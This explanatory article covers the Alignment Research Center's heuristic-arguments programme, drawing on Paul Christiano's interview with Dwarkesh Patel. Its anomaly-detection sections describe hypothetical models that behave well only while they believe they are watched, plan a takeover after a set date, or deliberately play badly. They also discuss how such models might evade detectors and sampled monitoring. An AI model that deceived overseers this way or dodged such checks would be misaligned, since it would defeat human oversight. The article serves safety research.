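# Can neural networks be formally explained? Dwarkesh Patel's doubts about the Alignment Research Center's heuristic arguments, and Paul Christiano's defense

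## What did ARC mean by an explanation of a neural network?

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right outputs on a large number of examples. No programmer decides what any single weight is for, and the engineers who train a network usually can't explain why it behaves as it does. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the safety of advanced AI, has been trying to define mathematically what would count as an explanation, with the aim of finding such explanations automatically.

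Paul Christiano headed ARC in 2023. He had earlier run the language-model alignment team at OpenAI and led the invention of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot on people's judgments of its answers. That October, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him for about three hours in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* and spent more than half an hour on ARC's project.

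Christiano started from the observation that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, answers questions politely and declines to help with a coup. Watching it do so a thousand times doesn't tell you what causes the good behavior, or whether that cause will still be present next month in a different setting. If engineers knew the cause, they could check for it directly, including in cases too confusing for a person to judge from the output.

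Patel could see what an explanation in words might be, even one as long as an essay. But a large model has trillions of parameters (weights) and performs an enormous number of operations on them, so he asked, "What does an explanation of why an output happened even mean?"

### A proof with the standards lowered

Christiano immediately conceded part of this. The explanation for a single output is just that you ran the model and it produced that output, and ARC didn't expect to find a shorter one. ARC wanted to explain behaviors, meaning patterns that hold across a range of inputs. He told Patel that the best way to picture such an explanation was as a proof that the model has the behavior.

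His example was induction, which researchers at Anthropic had described in small language models. A language model reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the model tends to predict B. One can at least imagine a theorem that if tokens are drawn at random, subject to the pattern "A B ... A", the model will predict B 30% of the time. The proof would start from the weights and work forward through the network, deducing one property from another until it reached the prediction.

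One step of an explanation might estimate the covariance of two units in the same layer. Let h be the list of numbers, or activations, at the previous layer, and suppose that the two units compute the inner products u·h and v·h, where u and v are lists of weights. If the entries of h are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the covariance is u·v, which we can compute from the weights without running the network. If u·v is large, the two units will tend to rise and fall together. But the assumption about h is roughly true at best. A proof would have to bound every departure from it at every layer, and Christiano thought it pretty clear that nobody could do this for an interesting network.

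So ARC proposed to keep the step-by-step deduction of a proof but require less certainty. A full proof that GPT-4 does induction would be much larger than GPT-4, and ARC hoped for an explanation about the size of the model, or somewhat larger. Like a neural network, the explanation would be a general structure with a great many numbers filled in, and a human reader might not understand it.

Sampling, or running the network on many inputs and counting, gives a good estimate of how often a behavior occurs. Christiano still wanted a deductive explanation because even a million successes don't show which internal fact was responsible for them, which leaves nothing to compare a strange input with. He wanted to be able to notice when a model was behaving well for an unusual reason, or had behaved well only because it classified its situation as training.

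Patel also asked whether the explanation of a network with random weights would be the network itself, or something exponentially larger. Christiano thought there would be very little to explain, because a random network mostly behaves as you would expect a random function to. There is more to explain as training proceeds and the outputs begin to show regularities that chance wouldn't produce.

This answers the question of what an explanation could be, but it uses the word in a weaker sense than usual. An object with a trillion entries that nobody can read explains a behavior only in the way a gigantic computer-checked proof explains a theorem. You can verify it and compute with it, but it won't help anyone understand the behavior, so its value depends on what a machine can do with it.

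### What interpretability was missing

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability were already studying how networks work internally, and Patel asked what was wrong with that. Christiano said he liked the field quite a lot, but complained that when its researchers explain some phenomenon, nobody can say exactly what would make the explanation a good one. Science is easier when the goal is to predict something definite than when it is to "understand" in an undefined sense.

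Researchers can test a claim that part of a network produces a behavior by disabling or altering that part and checking whether the behavior changes as predicted. Christiano acknowledged this, and said that the little work that existed on formalizing explanation mostly took the same causal approach. But the informal standard still depends partly on people understanding what they find, and a large model may use concepts that people don't recognize.

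The obvious way to scale up the work of explaining neural networks is to train AI systems to do the pieces of it that humans now do. That works if the job can be divided into pieces small enough for a human. If a large model is too tangled to divide that way, researchers need a definition of success that doesn't depend on human judgment. ARC aimed to supply one.

Christiano still said that, across all work on alignment, interpretability should get more effort than ARC's project. He was also less worried than most people about automating interpretability. He saw ARC as a small part of the alignment portfolio and "quite a good bet overall". He was arguing only that a few people should try its approach.

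### The presumption of independence

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, published a year before the interview, lists three major challenges for its plan. The first is to define "heuristic argument" precisely enough that it can stand in for "explanation". The second is to find explanations specific enough to be useful, and the third is to check whether a given instance of a behavior happens because of a given explanation. ARC thought the first step should be possible and expected significant progress on it within six months.

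A heuristic argument is step-by-step reasoning to a best estimate. It is structured like a proof, but it can be revised when someone points out a new consideration. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) takes its first example from number theory, where mathematicians routinely reason this way. The task is to estimate how many pairs of twin primes, which are primes that differ by two, like 11 and 13, there are up to some large N. A random number in that range is prime with probability about 1/ln N. The chance that x and x + 2 are both prime is very hard to calculate, so you provisionally treat the two events as independent and multiply their probabilities, which gives about 1/ln² N and hence about N/ln² N pairs.

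That default is the presumption of independence. When nothing is known about how X and Y are related, one assumes that E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], where E stands for the average value. The paper credits the mathematician Terence Tao with stating the idea earlier in nearly this form.

The estimate can then be improved by accounting for how the two numbers are related. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimated count by about 30%. A correction can also show that an estimate was entirely wrong. The same multiplication predicts many prime pairs of the form x and x + 1, but one of the two numbers is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

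A less obvious example of an estimate collapsing is the equation a³ + b³ = c³. The naive heuristic gives probability 1 that it has solutions in positive whole numbers. A search up to a million finds none, but the heuristic gives that result about a 5% chance, so it could be bad luck. However, the solutions aren't independent of each other, because an algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one. More careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one, which lowers the probability from 1 to 0. The probability from a heuristic argument therefore accounts for chance but not for facts the reasoner has overlooked.

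Christiano and his coauthors sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and judged that for more than 75% of the conjectures they could find a heuristic argument that convinced them. They warned against taking the figure too seriously, since they were grading their own arguments without a formal standard. The figure is decent evidence that heuristic reasoning is widespread, but it gives no evidence that anyone can write down its rules.

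### The estimator that nobody has

Writing down the rules would mean building what the paper calls a heuristic estimator. This is an algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of heuristic arguments and returns an estimate of the quantity. The comparison is with a proof checker, which gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof. An estimator always returns a number, even with no arguments at all. Christiano and colleagues asked for six properties:

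- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates add up, so that the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- Proofs keep their force. A proof that X ≥ 0 can become an argument that holds the estimate of X at or above zero, whatever other arguments come with it.
- An irrelevant argument changes nothing.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing either.
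- If no argument gives a reason to think X and Y related, the estimate of XY is the product of the two estimates.

The irrelevance and independence conditions are informal, since a theory would still have to define "irrelevant" and "a reason to think". Even the conditions that look simple are easy to violate. For example, an estimator could return the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds on a quantity. If A and B each equal 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them, it estimates AB, A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B) at 1/2 each. These estimates sum to 2, even though the four quantities always sum to 1.

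ARC knew of no estimator with all six properties, and it didn't claim that the six would be enough. It also didn't require that a valid argument always bring the estimate closer to the truth. That would be desirable, but no estimator could guarantee it. If A, B and C are each +1 or −1, the default estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 moves the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate worse.

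For example, take three fair random bits x1, x2 and x3, and let A = x1 AND x2 and B = x1 AND x3. A and B are each true with probability 1/4, so if we presume they are independent, the probability that both are true is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. We can correct this estimate by noticing that A and B share the input x1. If x1 is 0, which happens half the time, both are false. If x1 is 1, then A equals x2 and B equals x3, which are independent, so both are true with probability 1/4. The corrected estimate is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, which is exact. The paper works through a slightly larger circuit with the same problem, where presuming independence at every gate gives 30/64 but the true probability is 1/4.

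### When the arguments disagree

One argument is easy to incorporate into an estimate, but several are harder to combine, as a third gate shows. Let C = x2 AND x3. A, B and C are all true only when all three bits are 1, so the chance of this is 1/8. Suppose, though, that the estimator receives only pairwise facts. Given only the overlap between A and B, it would multiply their joint probability by the probability of C, which gives 1/8 × 1/4 = 1/32. Using only the overlap between A and C, or between B and C, also gives 1/32. Each estimate uses a true fact, but their average is still 1/32 rather than 1/8.

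One plausible rule is to start from A and adjust B and C for their overlap with it, which gives 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16. Another is to multiply the three pair probabilities and divide by the product of the three single probabilities, which gives the correct answer, (1/8)³ ÷ (1/4)³ = 1/8. But the second rule fails for three copies of one coin flip. The pairs and the singles all have probability 1/2, so the rule returns 1, although the three copies all come up heads only half the time. Starting from A gives the right answer in this case. Each rule works on one example and fails on the other, but an estimator needs one rule that it can apply everywhere.

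Heuristic arguments can also give conflicting estimates. Christiano and colleagues considered a network of weighted one-way links and asked for the total weight of all the round trips that visit every node exactly once, where a trip's weight is the product of its links' weights. You can estimate the total from the average weight of the links leaving each node or from the average weight of the links arriving. Both estimates are reasonable, but they can differ greatly, even in sign. They called merging such estimates "one of the core challenges". In this case they found a way to do it by presuming independence one more time, but they wrote that a case with no plausible way of merging would be a serious obstacle to the whole aim. Christiano told Patel that ARC almost always worked on cases much simpler than even small neural networks, asking for instance how to reconcile two explanations that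 seem to conflict.

Two years later, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) added the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The paper's example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without any proofs, the estimate is 4.5 for each digit and 90 for the sum. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, a proof that the second is 4 lowers it back to 90, and after all twenty proofs it is 78, the true value. Before any proofs are given, the expected estimate after the first proof should be 90, because if it were higher, the current estimate should already be higher too. In symbols, with G for the estimator, Π for a set of arguments and Π′ for a subset of Π, G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

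This gives a way to reject bad merging rules but doesn't supply a good one. For example, a rule that always multiplies gives too low an estimate for every pair of AND gates that share an input bit, like A and B, and an error that regular is predictable. Christiano and colleagues saw that an estimator could satisfy the equation just by treating questions about its own estimates as a special case, so they tried a version that requires zero average error over a stated population of problems. For one basic problem, the expected product of several correlated normal variables, they showed that computing an accurate estimator of the simplest (linear) kind is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an arbitrary logic puzzle. Both the right formal statement of the principle and the search for an estimator remained open. ARC had allowed six months for significant progress,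 which looks optimistic in hindsight.

### Do statistics and logic belong together?

A more basic worry is that no such system exists. A researcher who spent about three months at ARC on a work trial came away believing this. On this view, statistical reasoning (treating things as independent) and logical reasoning (deriving one claim from another) are separate activities. Mathematicians happen to use both on the twin primes, but that doesn't show that a single theory underlies them.

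ARC's 2022 paper partly answers the objection that no common set of rules governs how people mix heuristic and deductive reasoning. In its worked examples, the only heuristic step is the presumption of independence and everything else is valid deduction, so a single argument already alternates between the two. The condition on proofs is meant to make the estimator a generalization of a proof checker. But the examples only show that people mix the two successfully, and ARC could not refute the objection without an estimator.

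The critic later withdrew the objection anyway, after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The argument that changed the critic's mind concerns a circuit with a five-bit output that never produces 00000 on any of an astronomical number of inputs. A random function would almost never do that, so something in the circuit ought to be responsible. The reason might be logical, such as a final step that always writes a 1. It might also be statistical. If the last bit depends on only three input bits, there are just eight cases, and random choice would make the last bit 1 in all of them once in 256 times. Anyone listing the possible reasons will need both kinds, and will need to combine them. The argument depends on the assumption that a surprising pattern must have a reason, which ARC holds as a conjecture.

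Some doubts remained. Cryptographers can build circuits whose behavior has a reason that nobody can find without a secret key, and some true mathematical statements have no proof, so a fully general theory of reasons will fail in some cases. The former critic still thought that the twin primes were a misleading way to promote the project and that ARC's results were too limited to show that heuristic arguments were a productive field. The critic also wanted the team to spend less time on universal questions of logic and more on what could be said about particular systems.

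## Would such an explanation catch a model that behaves well only while watched?

ARC mainly planned to use explanations for mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging an input when a model behaves as usual but not for the usual reasons. Ordinary anomaly detection works on measurements. For example, a factory might reject any part whose weight is far from the average. But a model's output can look normal even when something has gone wrong inside the model, so ARC wanted to check how the model produces it.

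The worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it expects a penalty otherwise, but would act differently if it could. Christiano gave Patel the example of a model that would stab people if it could get away with it, but never does so in training because it concludes on every input that it is being watched.

An explanation of why the model never stabs anyone must use the model's conclusion that it is being watched, because the same weights would lead to stabbing if the model concluded otherwise. So the explanation must contain some condition on the activations that held throughout training. A person might describe that condition as "I am being watched", but nobody has to find that description. In deployment, a program checks whether the condition still holds. When an input leads the model to conclude that nobody is watching, the condition fails, the explanation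 no longer applies and the program raises an alarm. The alarm means that the model is either about to stop behaving well or still behaving well for a new reason.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* states the task more generally. Let f(x) be a number that measures some property of the model's output on input x, and let E[f] be its average in training. For a new input x*, the task is to determine how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that made f vary in training. The post's example is a model that predicts videos but has a secret goal of maximizing paperclips. In training, its predictions vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. Later it gives false answers to help a robot rebellion, and the variation comes from its strategy instead. The same parts of the network are active in both cases, so looking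 for a previously idle part wouldn't help.

After an alarm, the developers could shut the model down and retrain it on the input that triggered it. ARC admitted that this might not be enough if a temporary shutdown would be a catastrophe, or if nobody could judge the input even after the alarm.

### Patel's objections

Every input produces different activations, so Patel asked how a detector could distinguish a new kind of reasoning from a new input. Christiano said the problem was even harder, because in a deceptive model the same circuits would probably interact in a surprising way, rather than a separate circuit switching on.

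Christiano thought the problem was easy as long as new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. If an explanation with a trillion numbers covers a trillion examples, it must rely on patterns that the examples share, so it should cover the next example too. Mark Xu of ARC had given a figure for this in a July 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. Suppose a detector has seen a million clean samples and flags every mechanism it hasn't seen before. It should raise a false alarm on only about one in a million further samples from the same source, and more data would lower that rate.

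Deployment also brings new kinds of inputs. Christiano hoped that most of these changes wouldn't affect the explanation. If the explanation depends only on how strongly the activations point in one direction, the detector can ignore any change at right angles to that direction. This assumes that harmless changes mostly don't affect the relevant features, and he was describing what ARC would like.

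Patel then asked about a model that was deceptive throughout training. If it had always been thinking that it would rebel once it could prove it was in the real world, the same thoughts in deployment would not be new. Christiano replied that this was the typical case he wanted to catch. The treacherous plan is the same in training and deployment, he said, but the answer to "am I being watched?" has changed, and the explanation depended on that answer.

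Xu had given a similar reply to Filan, who proposed a model that plans to behave until day 50 and then take over. Xu argued that if training stops at day 40, any explanation of the good behavior must use the fact that the date was always before day 50, which stops being true on day 50. I see no gap in this reply if the explanation includes the model's check of the date, but that is a big assumption.

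Patel asked whether the detector would have to run on every call, like an MRI scanner that the model could never take off. Christiano agreed that it would have to run often, but thought that checking one decision in a thousand could expose large-scale misbehavior. If decisions are checked independently at that rate, a rebellion involving 5,000 anomalous decisions has only about a 0.7% chance of escaping every check. But a single act would escape 99.9% of the time, so a model able to do irreversible harm in one step would need constant checking.

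A model that has read ARC's papers might try to make its reasoning look ordinary. Christiano said ARC has to rule this out because it plans for the worst case. He argued that a mind can't arbitrarily change the actual reasons for what it does. If it behaves differently in training and deployment, something inside it must distinguish the two, and a correct explanation of the training behavior has to include whatever does so. Patel wondered whether the difference could pass for ordinary variation between inputs. Christiano replied that the model would still have to do the work of creating a difference with the intended effect.

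That argument about causes is good, but ARC's search might still miss the right ones. An incomplete explanation could leave out the model's check for whether it is being watched, and then there would be nothing for the alarm to compare.

### Why would a revisable estimate help?

A heuristic argument can always turn out to have missed something. Patel asked whether mathematicians could still use one to publish a probability that the Riemann hypothesis is true, or that RSA encryption is secure. Christiano didn't think this would add much.

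The Riemann hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Christiano said there was already a simple argument for it: if the primes behave more or less randomly, they shouldn't have the strange periodic structure that would make it false. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by Mike Winer of ARC, gives an example that assigns each whole number the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. If these values behaved like independent coin flips, their sum up to N would typically be around √N, which is only about 33,000 when N is 2³⁰, or about a billion. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the sum never grows essentially faster than √N, so the presumption of independence predicts that the hypothesis is true, but mathematicians who knew this still wanted a proof.

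RSA is secure only if nobody can find a fast enough way to break it, for instance by factoring large numbers. A heuristic argument would imply that RSA is secure unless the problem has some structure that an algorithm can exploit. Christiano expected to get a better estimate of RSA's security from ordinary evidence, such as how often people find algorithms for problems of this kind.

Patel objected that an estimate of a model's behavior would also come with the caveat "unless there's some behavior I don't understand", and in alignment that behavior is what you're afraid of. Christiano answered that you can wait until a strange input arrives and then check whether the explanation still applies. You can simply test a proposed way to break RSA, but with a neural network the test may be very expensive, or you may have checked the model only on easy cases and have no other way to tell whether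 it has gone wrong on a hard one.

I think this answer works when the overlooked fact changes something the explanation depended on, because the detector can then flag the change even though nobody foresaw it. The detector won't flag a fact that leaves all those conditions intact.

The Riemann hypothesis is no longer an open problem. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof on November 20, 2026, found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof are correct, after several independent programs had checked them.

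The heuristic argument had therefore reached the right conclusion, which fits Christiano's guess to Patel that about 90% of the heuristic arguments mathematicians find really compelling are correct. But this is weak evidence for his project, because nearly everyone already expected the hypothesis to be true, and the proof is fully rigorous.

Like the explanations ARC hopes for, the proof is useful without being readable. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a version for humans, which ran past 250,000 pages and which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". But Lean already had exact rules for accepting a proof, whereas ARC still has none for heuristic arguments.

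### Harmful anomalies and harmless novelty

The rule that flags a takeover on day 50 also flags harmless changes. Xu pointed out that if a model was trained entirely before 2024, seeing the date 2024 is also a change in something that used to be constant. If the date affects how the model does its job, the explanation may depend on the date too.

Filan pressed Xu on situations that require a new response. Xu restated the objection with the example of a meteor about to hit Earth. You would want an AI to come up with a wild new plan to deflect it, but not to decide that everyone is distracted and this is the moment to rebel. Both would involve unfamiliar reasoning, and Xu called the problem of ruling out the rebellion without also ruling out the plan "in some sense, the heart of the issue".

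ARC's standard example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Normally the diamond appears on camera because it is there. If a robber tampers with the camera, it may show the same picture for a different reason. ARC proposed to list the reasons the diamond appears safe in training and how often each applies, then choose a small share ε that is larger than the combined share of all the bad reasons. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the cases is "plausibly good". The detector raises an alarm if even one plausibly good set fails to account for a new case.

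Suppose tampering accounts for 0.1% of the training cases and ε is 0.2%. The other reasons account for 99.9%, so they form a plausibly good set without tampering. A new case of tampering therefore sets off the alarm. A reason that accounts for 30% of cases can't be left out, so it never sets off the alarm. But a reason that doesn't involve tampering will also set it off if it accounts for only 0.1% of cases.

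ARC thought these false alarms were manageable. It was more concerned that an AI that had never seen a robbery in training might stop one with a clever defense, and that the detector might flag the defense just as it would flag tampering. For deceptive alignment, ARC suggested that it may be acceptable to flag all novel situations and have people oversee them. That would work if such situations were fairly rare and people could tell what was going on in them.

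A more ambitious idea was to use two sensors. Suppose the diamond is present half the time, and a camera and a scale each detect it 50% of the time. If you presume the readings are independent, you expect both sensors to detect it 25% of the time, but in training they do so 50% of the time. The explanation has to account for this extra agreement, which it can do because the diamond affects both sensors. If the AI protects the diamond in a new way, the sensors still agree because the diamond is there. If someone fakes the two readings separately, the diamond no longer explains why they agree. ARC thought this could work for simple kinds of explanation but had mostly set it aside until it knew in detail how explanations would work.

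ARC researchers later considered a related test, which would remove some of the AI's actions and check whether the predicted camera pictures still agree. The test relies on the idea that half-finished tampering may leave the diamond visible on one camera and missing on another, whereas half-finished honest work shouldn't. A former ARC researcher gave a counterexample that ARC had no solution to. If a robber is attacking all the cameras and the honest AI is defending them, removing half of the AI's actions leaves half of the cameras exposed, and the pictures conflict.

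The same researcher expected frequent false alarms, perhaps whenever a robber used a slightly different drill, while others at ARC thought it would take something more outlandish to trigger one. The researcher also doubted that a betrayal would count as anomalous. A scheming model always does whatever best helps it gain power. That means behaving well in training and attacking later, so in one sense it attacks for its usual reason. A definition of "usual reason" broad enough to avoid false alarms would also let the betrayal through.

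Christiano's example avoids the broad definition because it tests for a change in whether the model thinks it is being watched and ignores the motive. But someone then has to explain why that change matters and a change of year doesn't, and I don't think the interview does.

ARC often avoided the problem of defining an anomaly by assuming it had a slow, trusted model. An anomaly would then be any input on which a faster, untrusted model gave a different answer, and the task was to detect such inputs without running the slow model. The former researcher doubted that even this was feasible. In chess, for instance, the trusted model could be an exhaustive search, which takes exponential time, and the untrusted model could be a strong neural network. The two would often choose the same move, but it is hard to imagine which parts of the network would correspond to which parts of the search.

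Another ARC researcher replied that false positives were among the most serious objections, but that Christiano still thought ARC could overcome them. This researcher was more hopeful about a formal theory of heuristic arguments that worked for neural networks than about anomaly detection, and thought such a theory would probably be useful for something.

Experiments with simpler detectors have given mixed results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used models' internal features to flag test inputs that differed substantially from the training environment. Some detectors did well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues thought the methods might be good enough for low-stakes uses. The detectors didn't use ARC-style explanations, so the results show that the task is hard but don't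 test ARC's proposed solution.

By 2026, ARC had mostly set anomaly detection aside. Winer wrote for ARC that it would solve deceptive alignment if it worked, but that "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture". He couldn't say how it would work and didn't think anyone else at ARC could either. Outside ARC, an undated research plan called *MAD Agenda* aims to propose concrete conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress. This would begin to address Winer's complaint, but the problem as a whole would still lack a mathematical definition.

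### Asking what an investigation would find

Christiano has since described a use for explanations that doesn't require anyone to define a usual reason. In the comments on his post *Returning to ARC* (2026), which announced that he was leading the organization again, a reader asked how ARC could tell that a chess-playing AI had decided not to play well. Christiano replied that you would ask how likely the AI was to win. The estimate would be lower when the AI wasn't trying, because the explanation would capture how trying makes a win more likely, even though the word "trying" would never appear in the output.

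To detect a takeover attempt, you would estimate the probability that something would look horribly wrong if you investigated what the model did. Christiano expects that probability to spike when the model starts trying to take over. Investigating every action would be far too slow, but an estimator might give the probability for each one without an investigation.

This seems to me a better question than whether the model's reasoning is unusual. A new way of stopping a robber may completely change the model's reasoning, but it shouldn't make an investigator more likely to discover a theft. But answering this question requires an estimator that is accurate about rare events and can predict what investigators would notice, which depends on facts about the world that aren't in the network's weights.

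Christiano also concedes that the estimated probability would stay low if a model took over in a way you wouldn't notice even if you investigated. He suggested asking instead what people would find if they shut down all the AI and held a big investigation at the most damning moment. He thought that being able to answer this would achieve most of what ARC wants, but would still be "far from bulletproof". At some point ARC would have to refer to the causes of our observations, such as the diamond itself, as well as to the observations. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, he said he had some ideas about why this should be possible, but nothing close to a complete account.

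## Why should an explanation be as easy to find as the network itself?

A definition of "explanation" would help ARC only if a machine could find explanations for real networks. ARC's most optimistic plan is to search for the explanation while the network trains, using much the same method. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the network's errors. This works because some small change to the weights usually makes the network slightly better.

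Patel doubted that explanations can be found by gradual improvement, and suggested that you couldn't discover the laws of physics that way. He trailed off before asking a question, but Christiano recognized the objection and sympathized with it. Many explanations are rigid, in that a simple, precise rule governs a complicated system and similar rules don't work at all.

For example, suppose a program outputs 1 if an odd number of 1s appear among 20 particular bits of its 100-bit input. If you guess 19 of those bits correctly and get one wrong, your predictions on random inputs will be right exactly half the time, so you can't tell from the results that you were close.

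### Rigid rules in a smooth space

Christiano answered that the same objection seems to rule out GPT-4 learning any logic, since training also searches a smooth space. Networks learn some logic anyway, because a smooth space can contain rigid rules. For example, a unit that computes max(0, x + y − 1) from two bits x and y outputs 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, so it is an exact AND gate. If you change it to max(0, 0.9x + 0.9y − 0.8), it still outputs 1 when both bits are 1 but outputs 0.1 when only one is. Training can improve this slightly faulty AND gate in small steps.

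Some rules, including the 20-bit rule, have no such slope, so gradient descent struggles to find them, just as a person guessing would. This fits Christiano's argument, because ARC only has to explain networks that training managed to find. He hoped that finding the explanation and finding the network were "matched" in difficulty, so that anything that made the explanation hard to find would have made the network hard to find too.

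Training can improve a faulty AND gate because it scores the network's errors, and a faulty gate scores better than no gate. For the comparison to hold, a half-finished explanation would also have to score better than none, but ARC has no scoring rule under which it would.

ARC had made a more detailed argument in 2022. Suppose an explanation takes no more bits to write down than the network. Finding a k-bit network by trying every possibility takes up to 2ᵏ attempts, and trying every k-bit explanation would take no longer. Real training changes the network in small steps, so the argument has to hold at each step. If you have a good explanation of the current network, a small change to the network should require an equally small change to the explanation.

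ARC soon found that explanations can be larger than the thing they explain. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a rule that takes perhaps 200 bits to write down. A regularity in the grid's behavior might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells, which takes longer to describe than the rule. But such a pattern matters only if it appears. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, cause noticeable regularities only because they often arise by chance in a large grid of random cells. A search that examines random cells for as long as the simulation runs should find gliders about as quickly as the simulation produces them. ARC therefore conjectured that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding the model and running it.

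ARC had neither a strong argument for this conjecture in the worst case nor a convincing counterexample, and it called this step the likely main technical risk of the plan. It also thought that failure would point to a deeper problem, that an AI might predict the results of its plans in detail while no efficient test could separate the plans that keep people safe from those that only make the cameras show safe people. In that case, even perfect labels on the training examples wouldn't teach a model to tell them apart.

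Prime numbers were one of ARC's test cases. If n is prime and doesn't divide a, then aⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. 561 isn't prime, since it equals 3 × 11 × 17, but it also passes this test for every a that shares no factor with it. It passes for a different reason than a prime does, and mathematicians know a quick extra check that distinguishes it from a prime. ARC wanted to know whether an algorithm could find such checks by itself.

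### Christiano's reasons for expecting a match

Most people have a strong intuition that finding a network is easier than explaining it. Christiano told Patel that this intuition comes largely from machine learning and is much weaker for ordinary code. A programmer who writes a correct program usually knows why it is correct, so finding the code and finding the reason take about the same effort.

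But the programmer used the reason to choose the code, whereas gradient descent keeps any change that reduces errors, whether or not anyone could give a reason for it. Later in the interview, Christiano said that for much of the code people want to verify, the hard part is formalizing the proof. A programmer's reasons are easy to find as informal ideas, but ARC needs them in a formal language.

Christiano's better argument was that gradient descent uses an enormous amount of computation to search for a network, while a person trying to explain it looks at a few neurons and tries to work out what they do. Nobody runs a comparable search for the explanation, because nobody has defined what the search should look for. Researchers' inability to explain large networks today is therefore only weak evidence that a proper search would fail. This doesn't show that one would succeed, and Christiano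 said that ARC had "no idea about the empirics".

In *Returning to ARC*, he added evidence from history. Mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and have reliably explained them by hand, so gradient descent might be able to explain what gradient descent finds. This history is encouraging evidence that explanations can eventually be found. But ARC also needs finding an explanation to take about as much work as finding the phenomenon, and the history is weaker evidence for that, since a pattern that someone notices in an afternoon can take others decades to explain.

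Christiano also limited what ARC would have to explain. If two shapes happen to fit together, you can check that they fit, and there may be nothing more to explain. The same goes for a network that gets a billion answers right, because a large network has enough weights to fit that many by coincidence. A billion 16-bit weights hold 16 billion bits, more than enough for a billion yes-or-no answers. But there are about 10³⁰¹ possible 1,000-bit inputs. A network that is right on all of them can't have stored the answers separately, so something about its structure must be responsible.

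This does make the task smaller, which is why Christiano told Patel that a network with random weights needs almost no explanation. He meant that a smarter network has more behavior to explain, though Patel took him to mean that its explanation would be more compressed. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) later supported Christiano on random networks, but the structure that ARC most needs to explain appears only with training.

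### Does every surprising fact have an explanation?

Christiano's hope depends on two claims, either of which could be false. One is that every surprising fact about a computation has an explanation, and the other is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the fact. In *Returning to ARC*, he called it "very likely" that explanations exist, but put the odds that they are easy enough to find at "less than 50-50".

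The belief that such explanations exist is a form of what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle, the idea that if mathematics seems to contain an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would assume something was causing it. In a real example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1, and mathematicians have a heuristic argument for why.

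ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits, whose output always determines the input. Each circuit has 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. A random output ends in ten zeros once in 1,024 times, so you would expect about 1,024 matches. The chance of getting none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

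Some circuits never produce a match for an obvious reason. One that flips every bit, for example, turns ten zeros into ten ones. ARC conjectures that every circuit with this property has some fairly short explanation that a fast checking program would accept, while for 99% of random circuits the program would accept no explanation. If the program could never make a mistake, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That would mean, roughly, that whenever a puzzle has no solution there is a short proof that it has none, which most computer scientists doubt. ARC's conjecture allows a few mistakes, which makes it much weaker and easier to believe.

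ARC dropped an earlier version of the conjecture, about circuits that always output 1, partly because a program could check those circuits by trying a few inputs, without any explanation. ARC said that if the conjecture proved false for a substantive reason, it might stop believing that networks are explainable and change direction.

A researcher who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 found the principle dubious, partly because of the Hadamard conjecture. The conjecture states that for every multiple of 4 there is a square grid of that width, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but nobody at ARC could find a simple reason why it would be. So ARC was more or less committed to believing that the conjecture was either false or had a simple explanation that everyone had missed.

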